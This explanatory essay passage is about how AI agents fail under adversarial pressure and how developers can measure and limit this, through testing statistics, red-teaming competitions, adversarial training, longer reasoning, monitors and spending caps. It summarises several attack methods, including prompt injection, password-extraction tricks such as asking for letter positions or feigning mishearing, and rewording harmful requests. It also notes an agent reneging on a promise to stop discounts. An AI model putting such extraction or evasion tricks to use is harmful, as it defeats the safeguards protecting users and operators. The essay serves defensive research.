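Sometimes the training data lead most copies to the same mistake. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on ordinary tests but fails under other conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way. When position no longer indicated the answer, it could only guess, because it had learned the objects' positions and not their shapes.

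The training data never contradicted that rule. A network could also have used the shape, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Adding a few stars in the moons' corners would help, but adding more pictures with the same arrangement would not. Using a convolutional network would also help, because its design prevents it from relying on position in this task. Changing the design is less certain to work when nobody knows exactly which shortcut a network uses. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, and the transformer still misjudged rings.

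KataGo's "gift" mistake looks like a shortcut. Wu reports that the same shape occurs fairly often in normal games, where giving up the two stones is harmless. The form of the rule against repeated positions makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. When Wu changed the rule, the network's output did not change, even where the rule decided the game. His best guess is that the network learned "this shape is harmless" and missed the exception. The image networks that classified outlines filled with crosses as chain mail in 2026 probably made a similar mistake, relying on texture where people would use shape.

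Shortcuts and underspecification overlap, since chance may decide which of several shortcuts a network learns. If the training data strongly favour one shortcut, a newly trained copy will probably have the same gap. If several rules fit the data equally well and the network's design favours none of them, each copy may have a different gap. A developer can train several copies and check whether they share the fault. If they don't, combining their answers by vote may help, because an attack on one copy will often fail on the others. If they do, voting adds little, and the developer needs different data, a different design or a check in code.

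### Human blind spots

People also have gaps. Two lines of equal length look unequal when arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions, and fraudsters have fooled people with the same few stories for generations. Zhou cites earlier research in which people, like trained models, preferred convincing answers to correct ones. Geirhos and colleagues compare a model that relies on shortcuts to a student who memorises a textbook and passes a multiple-choice exam without understanding the material. They also describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

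Having a gap does not by itself make a system worse than a person, but people may recover from a mistake more easily. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but that their answers suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. People can also learn during an encounter. Tseng and colleagues say that a novice at Go can easily learn to defend against rings, and that the differences between kinds of ring hardly matter to a person. KataGo's weights stay the same from one game to the next, so it can lose to the same plan repeatedly.

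The argument that people can notice and correct their mistakes is strongest when the mistake is visible. A Go player sees the captured stones, but a fraud victim may notice nothing until the money has gone, too late to learn from the mistake. An optical illusion persists even after someone explains it, but a person who knows about it can check with a ruler. Some AI systems can also respond to new information while in use, though Claudius went back to offering discounts within days of promising to end them.

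People also differ from one another more than copies of a program do. Suppose a trick works on 5% of shopkeepers. A fraudster who tries it in 1,000 shops will succeed in about 50, and some of the other 950 owners may warn their neighbours or call the police. If copies of one AI agent run all 1,000 shops, the fraudster can test different tricks on one copy until something works, then use it in every shop. Nearly everyone sees the same optical illusions, so this is a difference of degree. Copies are also quicker to correct than people, because once the developer learns of the trick, a single update can reach all 1,000 shops overnight.

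## What exploitable gaps mean for reliability

Before running copies of one AI agent in 1,000 shops, a company will want to know how often the agent fails. The usual method is to run many trials and count the failures. This can give an upper bound on the failure rate with ordinary customers, but it provides very little information about what happens when a customer deliberately looks for ways to make the agent fail.

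### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the agent completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before that chance fell to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

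p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. A single failure in those trials would raise that limit to about 1.6 in a thousand.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this reasoning to a system that translates plain descriptions into a formal engineering notation and corrects its output until it passes automatic checks. All 604 test cases eventually passed, which supports a failure rate below 0.5% for prompts like those in the test. But a translation can pass the checks and still not match the original description, so this figure covers only failures the checks can detect.

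Drug researchers use the 3/n rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. A shop that counts only complaints, for example, will miss every customer who was happy with an undeserved refund. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of the 3,000 trials were in German, the limit for German-speaking customers is 3%, which is 30 times the overall limit.

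The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose one customer message in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the agent give everything away. A test of 3,000 random messages has a 97% chance of missing it, and the company would need 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The limit is still correct for ordinary customers, who almost never use the phrase. But a customer who knows the phrase can make the agent fail every time.

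Tests alone cannot establish very low failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that an aircraft met this target would take three billion flight hours without such a failure.

### Failures that no test has shown yet

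Agents rarely do open-ended work without failures, but developers can fix the failures they have seen. They then need to know the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. A classic way to estimate this is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 60 kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, about 6% of further sessions should contain a new kind.

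A developer who recalculates such a figure after every session, and stops at the first good result, will sometimes stop on a lucky run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on records of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. The shop in the earlier example needed about as many trials to get below 0.1%. The coding agents' limit is 100 times higher because new kinds of failure kept turning up.

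When an imperfect automatic checker did most of the checking, the number of sessions that needed a fully reliable check fell to 896, but the total rose to 8,943. The limit also counts all failures equally. Li and colleagues accept that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

Small tests can also miss failures that appear once a system handles billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a particular harmful behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, which let the researchers make forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same kind of users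 as the test queries, so they don't account for people who write queries to cause a failure.

An attacker can also wait until the test is over, which leaves nothing to detect during it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a stricter test before release cannot stop someone who interferes with the system only after it passes.

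### Evidence from attacks, proofs and public trials

Developers can examine the worst case more directly by having people or programs attack the system. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that most of the published language-model defences they tested failed once attackers adapted to them. A successful attack proves that a gap exists, but if every attack fails, other attackers, or the same ones with more time and computing power, might still find one.

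It therefore helps to measure how much effort an attack takes. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, had 40 people try to make an OpenAI model break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success when the model reasoned least before answering, and 22.6 when it reasoned most. But finding an exploit may take much more effort than using it, as with the ring attack on KataGo.

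A proof can cover every case at once, including those an attacker would look for. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds up 150,000 weighted inputs, changing each input by at most e can move the score by at most

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the weights average 0.01 in size, the sum in brackets is 1,500, so changing each input by up to 0.001 can move the score by at most 1.5. If a picture scores −7 and the verdict changes at 0, no combination of such changes can reverse the verdict. A verification program for a deep network has to calculate such limits layer by layer, and they often become too loose to prove anything useful.

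A proof also covers only what someone has stated exactly. The calculation above, for example, does not cover stickers. Programmers can prove that a checkout program never sells below cost, but nobody has a complete formula for a bad deal. Limit poker is a rare exception, because its rules are exact enough that researchers could calculate the worst case for Cepheus over the whole game.

Public trials expose models to attackers the developer did not choose. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a trial in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to break their rules. About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, and every model eventually broke every rule the participants targeted. On a subset of the attacks, ten tries produced nearly all the forbidden behaviours in most models.

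*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks in a later competition succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Even the lower rate means about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that participants were not running out of exploits, although repeated use of the same trick could produce a similar pattern. A competition with no successful attacks would be more reassuring, but the result would still depend on what participants had the time and motive to try.

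### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are harder to fool. They trained models with between 7.6 million and 12 billion parameters to classify text. Their main attack added ten tokens to the end of a text and adjusted them until the model changed its answer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

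*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no simple trend with size among three models that score answer quality. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally harder to fool than the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

Training on attacks helped more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of these and ordinary texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same level but used more computing power. They also resisted the attack better than smaller models when the added tokens came slightly before the end of the text. No model reliably resisted it when the tokens came at the beginning.

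### More reasoning before the answer

Developers can also have a model reason for longer before it answers. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in a shop that steers them away from the best purchase. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues gave open models 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained a language model to attack GPT-5.6 Terra and gave the attacker ten tries at each goal. The table shows how often the models resisted.

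| What the model had to do | Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the best purchase despite steering | GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7% | 90.0% |
| Make the best purchase despite steering | GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 48.3% |
| Ignore instructions planted in a text | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Refuse harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |
| Withstand ten tries by a trained attacker | GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.6% | 56.4% |

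More reasoning helped most when the right behaviour was clear. In the test with planted instructions, the model was told outright to ignore them, and longer reasoning gave it more chance to apply that rule. Harmful requests, however, are often ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers could reword such a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and more reasoning did little to prevent this. It also did little against the trained attacker, whose success rate fell by less than five percentage points at the higher setting, even without retraining.

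Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several messages. Most did better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data, and reports larger gains from reasoning in models that were already robust. If this is right, longer reasoning works best when combined with training on attacks.

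Longer reasoning can also create a new weakness if an attacker can read it. If each token has a chance r of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak somewhere in L tokens is

1 − (1 − r)^L

If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu, Xiang and their co-authors counted planted instructions that appeared in the reasoning as failures, one model's resistance fell from about 90% to under 20% as the reasoning grew longer. Such failures matter a great deal if the attacker wants to read a secret, but less if the attacker needs the model to act.

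### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

An agent can be unreliable even when nobody attacks it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on research tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Their 12 measures cover consistency, robustness to such changes, safety, and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

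If p is the agent's success rate when it repeats one task, they define its consistency on that task as

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1. One that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.04. A company can avoid giving the consistent agent the tasks it fails, but it cannot predict when the other one will fail.

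Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Newer models estimated their own success rates better and broke fewer rules. However, they still often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and some did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

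Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability alone won't ensure that agents are reliable. They agree that a perfect agent would be reliable, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving on to harder ones. Their study excluded deliberate attacks, in which a system's consistency can even help the attacker, as Rybka's consistency helped Nakamura.

### Making exploits too expensive

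If developers use broader training data and automate the search for attacks, exploiting their systems may eventually take more effort than it is worth. GPT-5.6 resisted most new attacks by GPT-Red, which is some evidence for this. A study of a password game provides a different kind of support.

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write programs that tried to extract a secret word from another language model. The game has seven levels. Levels 3 and 4 filter the answers, levels 5 and 6 filter the incoming messages, and level 7 uses all four filters. The attack programs beat levels 1 to 6, but none beat level 7. One program asked for each letter's position in the alphabet and turned the numbers back into a word. Another pretended to have misheard a word and asked what it could have been.

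The researchers then had the language model write new defences and tested them against 18 successful attackers. Each defence also had to answer harmless questions, so it could not win by refusing everything. Within ten rounds, the model had written defences that stopped all 18, even when it received no feedback on its earlier attempts. Stopping attacks was easier than finding them, probably because a filter for a known trick is simple to program.

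However, the 18 attackers had no chance to adapt to the new defences, whereas KataGo's attackers could adapt to its repairs. The password game is good evidence that a developer who finds a hole first can close it with little effort, but it does not show that the new defences had no holes.

Howe and colleagues measured how the costs of attack and defence grow. They calculated how much computing power an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the developer spent more on training against attacks. The result had roughly this form:

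attacker's cost = k × (developer's cost)^s

In spam detection, s was below 1 at every model size, so when a developer doubled the compute used for defence, an attacker could keep up by less than doubling theirs. With s = 0.5, for example, the developer would need four times as much compute to double the amount the attacker needs. But larger models took more compute to attack for the same defence compute, and if that trend continued, defence could eventually have the advantage. That projection is based on models of at most 12 billion parameters. A developer also trains a model once to protect every user, so defence is not hopeless even when s is below 1.

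### The case for new training methods

Zaremba and colleagues compare the current defence of language models to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find others. Adversarial training needs a set of attacks to train on, and nobody can list every possible attack in advance. Zaremba and colleagues also quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

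The best evidence that training needs new methods comes from Go, where a new attacker could still beat the program after nine rounds of attack and defence. Similarly, the text classifiers learned to ignore odd tokens at the end of a text but not at the beginning. In both cases, training produced a defence narrower than the rule a person would have learned.

Longer reasoning partly answers this argument. Zaremba and colleagues found that on clear tasks such as arithmetic, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as models reasoned for longer, even without training against those attacks. Newer models have also improved quickly. With little reasoning, GPT-5 never made the best purchase in the steering shop, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so about half the time. That comparison does not show whether the gain came from new methods or more of the old ones.

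Neither kind of progress settles the ambiguous cases. If people cannot agree on whether an answer breaks a rule, a better training method will not help until someone writes a clearer rule.

### Building systems that tolerate failure

A company that wants to use an agent now can assume that some exploit exists and limit what it is worth. The expected loss from attacks is

number of attempts × chance of success × loss per success

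Better training reduces an attacker's chance of success, but nobody can measure that chance for an attacker who has not yet appeared. A limit on losses, such as a weekly spending cap, works even when that chance is unknown.

Monitoring can limit the number of successful attacks. Singh tested a monitor that withdrew a system's permission to act when violations became too frequent. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Part of this drop occurred because the system carried out fewer tasks.

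Protections work best together when they fail in different ways. In the password game, the most successful search method produced attackers that beat the four separate filters 70%, 70%, 100% and 90% of the time. If those chances were independent, an attacker would get past all four about 44% of the time. None did, because getting past the filters on answers usually required asking for the password in code, and the filters on messages caught that request. Claudius and Seymour Cash, by contrast, tended to fail in the same way.

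Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants have been able to spread despite being unreliable because programmers can reject bad suggestions before they take effect. They think agents that work more independently should have to be more reliable. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but it should not work alone.

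If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, though, reviewing each one for a minute takes 167 hours. A shop might review only the largest actions, but that leaves small exploits open to anyone who can repeat them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends also measuring how well an agent can recover from failures. A shop can reverse a refund, but it can't undo the leak of a password, and a monitor that reacts to violations acts only after the first one. The safest way to protect such a secret is to keep it where the agent can't read it.
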